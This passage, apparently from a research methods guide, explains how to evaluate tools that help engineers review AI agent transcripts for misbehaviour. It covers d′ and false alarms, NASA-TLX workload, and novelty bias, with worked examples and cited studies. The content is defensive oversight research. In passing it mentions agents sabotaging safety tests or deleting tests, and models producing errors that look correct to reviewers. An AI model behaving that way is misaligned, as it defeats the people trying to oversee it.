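| | Plain logs | Viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 10 flawed transcripts) | 6 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms (of 10 innocent transcripts) | 1 | 4 |
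| Correct judgements | 75% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With the viewer, this engineer finds two more flaws but wrongly flags three more transcripts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, explains such results in terms of sensitivity, which is the ability to tell flawed transcripts from sound ones, and the criterion, which is the level of suspicion at which the engineer flags a transcript. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

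The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average suspicion that flawed and innocent transcripts arouse, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls. For the plain logs, d′ is z(0.6) − z(0.1) = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. For the viewer, it is z(0.8) − z(0.4) = 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. A d′ of zero means that the engineer can't tell the two kinds of transcript apart. These values imply that an engineer shown one flawed and one innocent transcript side by side would pick out the flawed one 86% of the time with the logs and 78% with the viewer. With the viewer, the engineer flags more transcripts of both kinds and is slightly worse at telling them apart.

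The percentage of correct judgements also depends on the reviewer's criterion for flagging a transcript. With a d′ of 1.5 and equal numbers of flawed and innocent transcripts, a reviewer with a neutral criterion would be right 77% of the time. An equally perceptive reviewer who is very reluctant to flag anything might catch 40% of flaws, raise false alarms on 4% of innocent transcripts, and be right 68% of the time. This 9-point difference is nearly as large as the 10-point gain in the viewer study.

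Tools can shift the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had one of four kinds of AI assistance. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before deciding that the theme was present. A viewer that labels steps "suspicious" might have the same effect on engineers.

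One engineer's d′ is very imprecise. The difference between 1.5 and 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could easily be chance, and only an average over many engineers would be informative. A perfect score also makes d′ infinite. The common log-linear correction adds 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of flawed and innocent transcripts. An engineer with a perfect score then gets a d′ of 3.4.

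The formula also assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of transcript, which the team can't test with yes-or-no answers. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend using ratings to test it. If engineers rated their suspicion from 1 to 6, the team could also calculate the AUROC, which doesn't depend on where each engineer sets the criterion.

### When every transcript is flawed

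If all the test transcripts contained misbehaviour, the thirteenth engineer would appear to improve from 60% to 80% with the viewer. The results would not include the false alarms, because every flagged transcript would contain misbehaviour, and an engineer who flagged every transcript without reading any would score 100%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test with only bad outputs could be. Five AI models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements. The models also saw accounts, in varying detail, of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. At every level of detail, the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58%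 to 96%. On a test set of only bad recommendations, that model would have looked almost perfect, even though it was rejecting nearly everything.

A detection rate published without a count of innocent cases is a sign of this mistake. Papers should report hits and false alarms separately for each tool, so that readers can calculate d′ or weigh the two errors themselves.

### When flaws are rare

Testing equal numbers of flawed and unflawed transcripts estimates both error rates efficiently, but flaws are probably rare in real use, which would make false alarms more common. The table applies the thirteenth engineer's rates to 1,000 transcripts to show how this changes the comparison between tools.

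| | Logs: flaws caught | Logs: false alarms | Viewer: flaws caught | Viewer: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 flawed | 300 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| 10 flawed | 6 | 99 | 8 | 396 |

For each extra flaw the viewer catches, it adds 1.5 false alarms when half the transcripts are flawed and about 150 when 1% are. Even 150 may be acceptable if the flaw is an agent sabotaging a safety test and a false alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, but not if each alarm stops a deployment.

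The rates themselves may also change when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became rarer, people labelling images missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one condition where 10% of images contained a target, the average miss rate was above 50%. Engineers who catch 80% of flaws in a study may therefore catch a smaller share at work if flaws are rarer there.

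A fully realistic test is rarely feasible. At 1% prevalence, an engineer would have to read 1,000 transcripts to see ten flawed ones, which would take 83 hours at five minutes each. Researchers can instead include more unflawed transcripts than flawed ones, withhold the proportion from participants, and report what the measured rates would imply at several plausible prevalences.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

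In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for better ways to check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent estimated a ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

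The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. But participants used each kind of summary on different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four in the existing interface and four in a new one built around the checklist. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and which tasks appeared in which interface. Hedges' g in the table is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

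| Outcome | Existing interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all judgements (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (about 0 to 1.9) |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none. With the judgements pooled and the log-linear correction applied, d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.2, but this large increase depends on only two judgements.

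According to the abstract, the new design reduced the time participants spent finding errors, but the interval for the reduction includes zero. The comparison also leaves out the errors people missed, so the two averages may come from different people and different tasks. The result for confidence in missed errors has the same weakness, with 11 misses per interface. It still matters, because people who are confident in a wrong judgement are unlikely to check it again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The interface showed a tick when the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met.

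### Confidence in code that doesn't work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they worked with a coding agent. The researchers assigned each participant six short tasks. In two the agent wrote correct code, in two it wrote faulty code that failed the automatic checks, and in two it wrote faulty code that passed them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

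Participants fixed the silent defects in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they hadn't, so a study that used confidence as its main outcome would have found little difference between success and failure.

Counting how much people checked would also have been misleading. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as running an example or asking the agent to review its code. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero, but rerunning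 the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it.

The study's main results don't include how often participants wrongly changed correct code, so readers can't calculate d′. All participants used the same interface, so the study also can't show whether a different one would help.

### When people misjudge their own speed

Time can be the main outcome if the claim is that a tool saves time and the quality of the work stays the same. Researchers should measure time directly, because people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

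*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The developers first listed the tasks, and the researchers then randomly chose the ones on which AI was allowed. Developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The measured times were also self-reported, but developers recorded them task by task, which is easier than estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI.

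Those tools are now out of date. METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger.

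The problem was that the experiment left out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant never finished any task assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran agents in the background while doing other work, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. METR is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and designs in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none.

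The viewer team can avoid part of this problem by choosing the transcripts itself. It should still report how many engineers drop out or skip transcripts with each tool, because engineers who love the viewer may put little effort into the plain logs.

Self-reports remain common because they are easy to collect. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

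### Planted and natural flaws

Results on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, and they depend on which flaws the team plants. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed one silent defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time, a difference the researchers had not seen in piloting. A different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten papers, and says its most important limitation is that no one knows how closely these resemble natural errors. It sampled error types evenly, although some types may be far more common or more serious in practice. Errors planted by people may be even less representative of those in AI-written work, because they may be too easy to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on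 human feedback pushes models towards work that looks correct to human judges, so their errors may be harder for reviewers to spot than human ones.

Natural flaws pose a different problem. Researchers know only about the ones somebody has already found, which are probably easier than average to find. A supposedly flawless transcript may also contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, and if an engineer spots it, researchers will record a false alarm instead of a hit.

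A sensible compromise is to use both kinds and report them separately. Someone who didn't design the viewer should plant the flaws, because its designers know what it shows well. The team should also make harmless edits to the transcripts without flaws, so that engineers can't score well just by noticing signs of editing. Independent experts should recheck every false alarm on a natural transcript.

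### When the correct answer is in dispute

Some judgements have no single correct answer. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could answer that there was "insufficient information" to confirm a result. The researchers had planned to score every answer as right or wrong, but realised during the study that "insufficient" was reasonable for some tasks. Before the analysis began, one of them decided which tasks these were. That is much better than deciding after seeing which interface would benefit, though it would have been better still to have a second person judge the tasks too.

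Engineers can also disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. If an agent deletes an obsolete test, some will call it tidying up and others cheating. At least two experts should label each transcript independently before the study, without using the viewer or the participants' answers. The paper should report how often they agreed and whether the result changes when disputed transcripts are left out.

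Wrong labels usually make a real difference look smaller. If a proportion e of labels is wrong at random, an engineer whose true accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the expert labels are wrong, every measured difference between tools is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8. This holds only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the tool. If the experts labelled transcripts in the viewer, they could miss the same things as participants who use it, and the errors would favour the viewer.

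### When to measure preference

Preference is the right main outcome when the claim is about preference. For example, a team may want to know which of two layouts engineers would choose to use every day, or which of two equally accurate tools to buy. Preference can also be the best available measure when a good result depends on what the user wants, such as which details a summary should put first.

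The wording of the question matters, however. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants ranked the three summaries and the original interface. The original interface came last for overall preference, with an average rank of 3.0. When eight of the participants ranked the same four options by how well they supported checking the agent's work, the original interface came first, with an average rank of 2.0. Asking engineers which tool they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one they believe helps them catch errors, let alone which one does. Novelty can also inflate a tool's ratings.

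## Measuring workload with NASA-TLX and its alternatives

A tool that doesn't help people catch more problems can still be worth using if it makes the work less tiring. Workload is the burden a task places on a person, and researchers usually measure it with NASA-TLX (the NASA Task Load Index), a six-item questionnaire that participants complete after the task. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 522 papers that used NASA-TLX between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In 2024, nearly one in ten CHI papers used it.

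NASA-TLX takes a minute or two to complete, so it suits studies with long sessions. But papers often report it poorly, and a low workload score doesn't show that people did the work well.

### Six ratings and fifteen comparisons

NASA-TLX dates from 1988 and comes from aviation, where designers needed to know whether a cockpit design overloaded pilots. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden a person bears to reach a particular level of performance. Two people can therefore do the same task equally well and have very different workloads. Hart and Staveland collected ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations, and used the results to choose six subscales.

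Suppose one engineer in the viewer study gives these answers after reviewing transcripts as plain logs:

| Subscale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
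| Performance | How successful the person felt (0 is best) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 980 |

Each rating runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The weights come from comparing the six subscales in all 15 possible pairs. For each pair, the engineer picks the subscale that contributed more to the workload, and a subscale's weight is the number of times the engineer picks it. The original TLX score is the weighted average, 980 / 15, or 65. Raw TLX skips the comparisons and uses the unweighted average, 300 / 6, or 50. If the team also drops physical demand because the task isn't physical, the score becomes 290 / 5, or 58.

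The engineer's experience is the same in all three cases, so a reader who doesn't know which version a paper used can't compare its scores with those from other papers. Dropping a subscale also changes the size of the effect. If the viewer lowers the other five ratings but not physical demand, dropping physical demand turns a 10-point fall in the six-item average into a 12-point fall in the five-item average.

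### Whether to collect the weights

Hart and Staveland added the weights because people mean different things by workload. One person's rating may reflect how difficult the task was, and another's how hard they tried. The weights were supposed to reduce these differences between people.

Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, point out that the comparisons put arbitrary limits on the weights. No subscale can count for more than a third of the score, even for someone who thinks only mental demand matters, and anyone who ranks the subscales consistently has to give one of them no weight. They also cite an analysis that found the reduction in variability came from averaging the six ratings, not from weighting them. Kuo and colleagues cite several papers, including Virtanen and colleagues (2022), for the view that weighting takes time and has unclear benefits.

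One reason to keep the weights, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) argue in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, is that they show what made a task demanding for each person. Among the seven people who completed the full procedure, the average workload of a short visualisation task was 65 with weights and 52 without, because participants gave the most weight to mental demand and time pressure. The full procedure took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the ratings alone, and people found it more frustrating. These figures are rough because the study had only 20 complete responses across three versions of the questionnaire.

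Hart's 2006 review of 550 studies, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, includes 29 that compared the weighted NASA-TLX with the unweighted Raw TLX. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". For a small tool study, Raw TLX is the better choice because it is simpler and nobody has shown that the weights reliably help.

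### What a single score means

Averaging the subscales assumes that ten points of frustration count the same as ten points of mental demand. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) tested which arithmetic the ratings support. They found that, in most situations, a subscale behaves like an interval scale (one with equal steps) across a group of people, but only ranks ratings from less to more for an individual. They also found that neither the weighted nor the plain average combines the six subscales meaningfully, and recommended analysing each subscale separately.

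The objection matters because the weight given to each subscale can change which tool has the lower workload score. Suppose mental demand is 80 and frustration 20 with one tool, and 60 and 50 with another. With equal weights, the first tool has the lower average, 50 against 55. If mental demand counts double, the second tool has the lower average, 57 against 60, and the ratings alone can't settle which result is right.

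Hart takes a more favourable view. Ratings on the six subscales tend to rise and fall together, which Hart attributes to a single underlying workload, and the separate ratings can help designers find the source of a problem. But authors who report only the subscales can choose the ones that improved.

Joost de Winter, a human-factors researcher, offers a different defence. He treats a NASA-TLX score as only the result of filling in a form and applying a scoring rule, and considers it useful if it predicts something people care about. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock explain this position in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (2019) and note that workload ratings have helped improve aircraft design.

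However, their own evidence shows that performance is hard to predict from workload. They list ten comparisons of NASA-TLX with performance on demanding tasks, from studies of 101 to 342 people. Higher overall workload was associated with significantly worse performance in only four, and the strongest correlation was −0.35. These correlations compare different people doing the same task, so they don't rule out a closer link when one person uses two tools. But they are a good reason not to treat a workload score as a substitute for measuring performance.

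Absolute scores are also hard to interpret. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another review in which two groups who had only waited scored 12 and 15. A score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean a third more workload than a score of 60, because equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in workload. Hart knew of no accepted threshold above which workload is too high. A score of 50 for the viewer therefore means little until the team compares it with the same engineers' score for the logs.

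### Seventy-five papers and 22 names

Babaei and colleagues found 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload, all but two of them with NASA-TLX. They examined a random sample of 75 in detail.

Only 16 papers stated whether they used weights, and 14 of those did not use them. Only five papers reported whether participants answered on paper, on a computer or in some other way. Fourteen described altered scales, most often with seven or ten points instead of the usual 21. Twenty compared the subscales without calculating an overall score, and two used only the mental demand item. The papers used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measured, including task difficulty, effort and cognitive load.

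Calling a NASA-TLX score "cognitive load" can mislead, because readers may take the term to mean something narrower. It comes from educational psychology, where it refers to the demands that learning places on limited working memory. NASA-TLX also covers time pressure, physical activity and irritation, so a paper that uses it to report lower cognitive load may have found only that people were less annoyed.

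Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for precise percentages, but a reader can easily check a new paper for the same faults. Two common signs are a chart of "NASA-TLX" results with fewer than six bars and a workload score reported without its range. The range matters because a score of 6 would be high on a seven-point scale but low on a 20-point one.

### Testing the questionnaire itself

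Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether NASA-TLX works for an ordinary computer task. A hundred people typed sentences using only the space bar. A highlight moved across groups of letters on the screen, and participants pressed the bar when it reached the group they wanted. The highlight stayed on each group for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Each person used only one version.

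Each participant typed twice, once after an easy memory exercise and once after a hard one. After each round they completed Raw TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ), in which people rate from 0 to 4 how heavily a task drew on each of 17 capacities, such as short-term memory. The researchers analysed data from 98 people after losing some data to a fault.

| Test | Raw TLX | MRQ |
|---|---|---|
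| Agreement among the items (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Average after the easy and the hard memory exercise | 49.9 and 50.6 | 1.50 and 1.48 |
| Average for easy and hard typing | 52 and 48 | 1.42 and 1.56 |
| Correlation with typing speed | −0.23 | −0.16 |

Both questionnaires did well on reliability. An alpha above 0.7 is the usual standard for items that belong together, and the memory exercise made almost no difference to ratings of the typing. (The researchers didn't check that the harder exercise was more demanding for these participants.)

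Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of only 0.23, though two measures of the same thing should correlate strongly. This estimate comes from 196 pairs of scores, two pairs from each person, so it is less precise than an estimate from 196 independent pairs. But the correlation is low enough to show that a result on one questionnaire can't replace a result on the other.

The most worrying result for NASA-TLX is that people who did the hard version reported slightly less workload than people who did the easy one (p = 0.19). Having too few participants probably doesn't fully explain this. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 11 points lower to 3 points higher for the hard version, so the increase the researchers expected is probably small if it exists.

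The hard version may not have been much harder, though. The highlight moved an average of 11.8 steps per character in the hard version and 5.6 in the easy one, but each step took half as long in the hard version, so typing a character took about 5.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 in the easy version. Each participant also used only one version, so they had to decide what counted as a high rating without another version for comparison.

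Ratings seem to be more sensitive when people can compare conditions. In the experiments by Kuo and colleagues, 162 people each did one of three tasks, which were drafting an email, shopping on a website and questioning a chatbot. Each person did a baseline version of the task, a more complex version, and a version with a badly designed presentation. In all three tasks, both harder versions had significantly higher Raw TLX scores than the baseline, by 3 to 13 points out of 100. A team that wants to compare workload should therefore use a within-subjects design if it can.

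### Two tools that lowered workload

Suh and colleagues also measured workload in their study of Atlas, which displays an agent's decisions as a branching tree that includes the options the agent rejected or postponed. They compared Atlas with an ordinary workspace that had a chat panel and a file viewer, where the same information appeared in the agent's running commentary.

On a scale from 0 to 20, median workload was 12.0 with the ordinary workspace and 8.8 with Atlas (p = 0.0004), equivalent to 60 and 44 out of 100. Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas, mainly in mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Since both sessions had the same time limit, lower time pressure means that participants felt less rushed, not that they finished sooner.

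This is good evidence that participants found the work less demanding with Atlas. It doesn't show that they understood the runs better, because nobody scored their conclusions against ground truth, and Suh and colleagues state that the study doesn't establish an improvement in verification accuracy. They do report one encouraging case from a later week-long trial, in which a participant had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the right dataset.

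AgentStepper, a debugger for coding agents from February 2026, was tested in a smaller study that measured success. Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates answered questions about one agent's run and looked for the bugs that had made two other agents fail. Six used AgentStepper and six used ordinary logs. After each task, participants rated their workload on five of the six NASA-TLX subscales. The developers left out physical demand because they considered it irrelevant to work at a computer.

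The AgentStepper group reported lower workload on every subscale in every task, and their average frustration was less than half that of the other group. Only three of the 15 differences were statistically significant, and with six people in each group, one or two who find everything stressful could change the averages considerably. Both groups answered the same five questions, so omitting one subscale doesn't invalidate the comparison between them, but an overall score from this study couldn't be compared with a six-item score from another.

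People using AgentStepper found the bug in six of ten attempts, compared with two of twelve for people using logs. Scores on the comprehension questions hardly differed, with medians of 67% and 64%. The 22 bug-finding attempts came from only eleven people, so the difference in success is weak evidence that the tool helps. Still, these results make the lower workload more reassuring, because there is no sign that people saved effort by doing the job badly.

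### When lower workload means less checking

Users can most easily reduce the workload of checking by checking less. Suppose an engineer reads all the tool calls in the plain logs, rates the workload at 60 and catches eight of ten planted cases. With the viewer, the same engineer reads only the summaries, rates the workload at 40 and catches five. If a paper reported only the NASA-TLX scores, the viewer would look like a success.

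Matthews and colleagues write that people monitor how hard they are working, and when the load feels too high they may try harder, lower their standards or cut corners. A rating at the end of the task reflects the load after these adjustments. In a driving study they cite, people reported less effort when the lanes were wider, even though they drove considerably faster.

The performance subscale makes the problem worse because it asks how successful people felt. An engineer who has missed a deleted test usually doesn't know it. If the viewer makes this engineer feel more successful and the performance rating improves from 40 to 10, Raw TLX falls by 5 points even if the other ratings stay the same. Such misplaced confidence was common in the study of silent code defects by Dissanayake and colleagues.

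Higher workload can also be a good sign. A viewer that shows an agent's rejected options gives engineers more to think about, and they may catch more sabotage as a result. Hart notes that good performance on a difficult task can require a very high workload, and that monitoring tasks can have a high workload because they are so boring, even when they appear to demand little.

Papers therefore need to report workload beside a detection measure such as d′ or the percentage of correct judgements, with an interval for each. If workload falls and the interval for detection rules out any loss that matters, the tool saves effort. A small study often can't rule out such a loss. If the twelve engineers had averaged the same accuracy with both tools and the spread of differences had been unchanged, the interval for the difference would have run from about −9.5 to 9.5 points. A drop in workload would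 then have been compatible with missing many more problems.

Records of what people did can help explain the result. If the viewer logs which steps engineers open, the team can see whether the engineers reached the important evidence faster or never looked at it.

### Other ways to measure workload

The simplest alternative is a single question about effort. On the Paas scale, people rate their mental effort, and Pahr and Di Bartolomeo cite a study suggesting that one overall rating can be a good estimate of workload. A single rating avoids the problem of combining subscales, but it doesn't show why a tool is demanding. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, people answer one question repeatedly during the task. This would suit a three-hour review of transcripts, because a rating at the end can't distinguish one exhausting transcript from steady effort throughout, but the interruptions might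 disturb the reading.

The MRQ is more specific than NASA-TLX. Knowing that a layout makes people search a cluttered display helps a designer more than a high frustration score does. Babaei and colleagues chose the MRQ partly because earlier work had found it better than NASA-TLX at distinguishing multitasking from single tasks. But few studies have validated it, and some of its items, such as those on judging emotion from tone of voice and recognising shapes by touch, are irrelevant to reading transcripts.

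Cognitive-load questionnaires separate the difficulty of the material from the difficulty that its presentation adds. In principle this is what the viewer team wants to know, since the viewer can't make an agent's behaviour simpler but can make it easier to read. Babaei and colleagues recommend the questionnaires by Klepsch and colleagues and by Leppink and colleagues for measuring cognitive load. Both come from research on learning, so the team would need to check that engineers interpret the questions as intended.

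A secondary task measures workload without asking for opinions. The engineer might press a button at each beep while reading transcripts, and slower reactions would suggest that the reading leaves less spare capacity. Reaction times are also easier to compare than ratings, because 600 milliseconds is twice as long as 300. However, the extra task adds work, and people differ in how much attention they give it. Listening for a beep may also draw on different capacities from reading, so reaction times could stay the same even if the reading became much easier.

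Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain, can track changes in workload from moment to moment. They require equipment and a resting measurement for each person, and they also respond to things other than workload. Pupil size changes with screen brightness, so it could differ between a viewer with a dark background and logs with a white one even if the workload were the same. Matthews and colleagues cite a study in which workload ratings and measures from five kinds of sensor were largely unrelated. A team that collects several measures should decide beforehand what it will conclude if they disagree.

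### Simulated ratings

Kuo and colleagues propose Synthetic TLX, a way to estimate workload without participants, in which an AI agent predicts the ratings that people would give. They compared predictions from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ratings of their 162 participants. The agent did best when they told it to imagine being a human and had it do the task before giving its ratings. With this setup, its average ratings for the chatbot task had a correlation of 0.83 with people's.

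That figure, calculated from 54 pairs of averages (one for every combination of subscale, version and group of scenarios), is less impressive than it sounds. An agent can get much of the way to a high correlation by knowing that computer tasks take a lot of thought and little physical activity, but this doesn't help it judge which version of an interface is better.

The agent was much less reliable at comparing versions. On the shopping website, people gave the badly presented version an average of 33 out of 100 and the more complex version 26. The agent reversed the order, giving them 25 and 31. Its explanations left out one of the main annoyances, that item names appeared only when the pointer was over them. The agent also reversed the order for the email task, although the difference between people's scores there was small and not statistically significant. For the baseline email, it predicted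 an average of 10, while people reported 48.

A team that used these predictions to choose between two viewers could easily pick the more irritating one. Kuo and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons and don't intend the method to replace user studies. The method may still help find obvious faults in a prototype before any engineer sees it, but researchers should not report the predicted ratings as evidence of people's workload.

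### Choosing, administering and reporting a measure

A team should first decide whether it needs a workload measure. Babaei and colleagues found several papers that used NASA-TLX without any research question about workload. If the claim is only that engineers catch more misbehaviour with the tool, the questionnaire takes up participants' time and gives the team another chance to find a favourable result.

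Raw TLX with all six original subscales is a sensible default for testing whether a tool makes oversight less demanding, because its faults are well known and readers can compare the result with other studies. For a narrower claim, a narrower measure is better. A team that wants to reduce frustration can make that subscale its main outcome, as long as it reports the result as frustration, not workload. Anyone who rewrites or removes items should give the questionnaire a new name and, as Hart advises, test it again before relying on it.

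Participants should answer immediately after using each tool, before they see the next one, and in the same format each time. The item definitions should stay on the screen. The performance item needs a reminder that a low rating means success, because the other five run from low to high and people easily misread it. Ratings of one task can depend on the task before it, which is another reason to alternate which tool comes first.

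Before collecting data, the team should choose either the overall score or one subscale as its main workload outcome. The paper should still report all six subscales, the range, the number of points, the format and whether the score uses weights. Ratings on scales like these may need different statistical tests from accuracy scores. For the viewer, an adequate report of an invented result might read: "Raw TLX (six subscales, 0–100, completed on screen after each tool) averaged 58 with plain logs and 47 with the viewer, a difference of −11 points (95% interval −19 to −3). Correct judgements rose from 60% to 70%, a difference of 10 percentage points (0.5 to 19.5)."

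## Controlling for novelty and participants' expectations

The engineers in the viewer study can see which tool is new, and they probably know who built it. That may change how they rate the viewer, and perhaps how well they work with it, regardless of its features. Practice can also distort the comparison, because they have read plain logs for years and are new to the viewer.

A novelty effect is a change in ratings or behaviour that occurs because a tool is new. A demand effect comes from participants guessing what the researchers hope to find, and a placebo effect comes from expecting the tool to work. The table lists the direction in which each of these effects, and unequal practice, can shift the results.

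| Mechanism | How it might work in the viewer study | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The viewer is a change from logs, so engineers pay closer attention | Usually favours the viewer, and fades |
| Demand | Engineers guess that the team wants the viewer to win | Usually favours the viewer, but can backfire if they resent the pressure |
| Placebo | Engineers believe the viewer will catch problems | Favours it in ratings, but may make engineers careless |
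| Unequal practice | Engineers know logs well, or get a tutorial only for the viewer | Prior experience favours logs, and the tutorial favours the viewer |

The first three overlap, since people often expect a new tool to be better. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. For example, an outside experimenter can reduce demand effects but doesn't make the viewer less new.

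### Identical tools with different labels

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, measured the effect of a label alone. They gave 48 people two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic details, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". They balanced the labels, the cosmetic details and the order across participants.

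Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". Participants rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher when it had that label, and they rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. Effects on performance were smaller and uneven. People missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse and had error rates up to 7.2% lower with the "new" keyboard, but their speed changed less. A positive attitude to technology in general did not stop the label from influencing people's judgements.

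The 77% figure (37 of 48 people, 95% interval about 63% to 88%) is the highest of several, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Even so, it changes how to interpret a preference result. At least ten of the twelve engineers would choose the viewer about 2% of the time if they had no preference, but about 45% of the time if 77% of engineers choose whatever is new.

### When the researcher made the tool

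In *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore. In the first experiment, 200 of them watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used "my new player", then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same.

| Participants | Interviewer | Chose interviewer's player | Chose the other | Same |
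|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Rickshaw drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| University students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| University students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, 103 people chose the interviewer's player and 41 chose the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Among the drivers who met the foreign interviewer, the ratio was 5 to 1. The students favoured the interviewer's player by about 2 to 1, and they are a better guide to how engineers might behave because both interviewers were graduate students and so roughly their equals.

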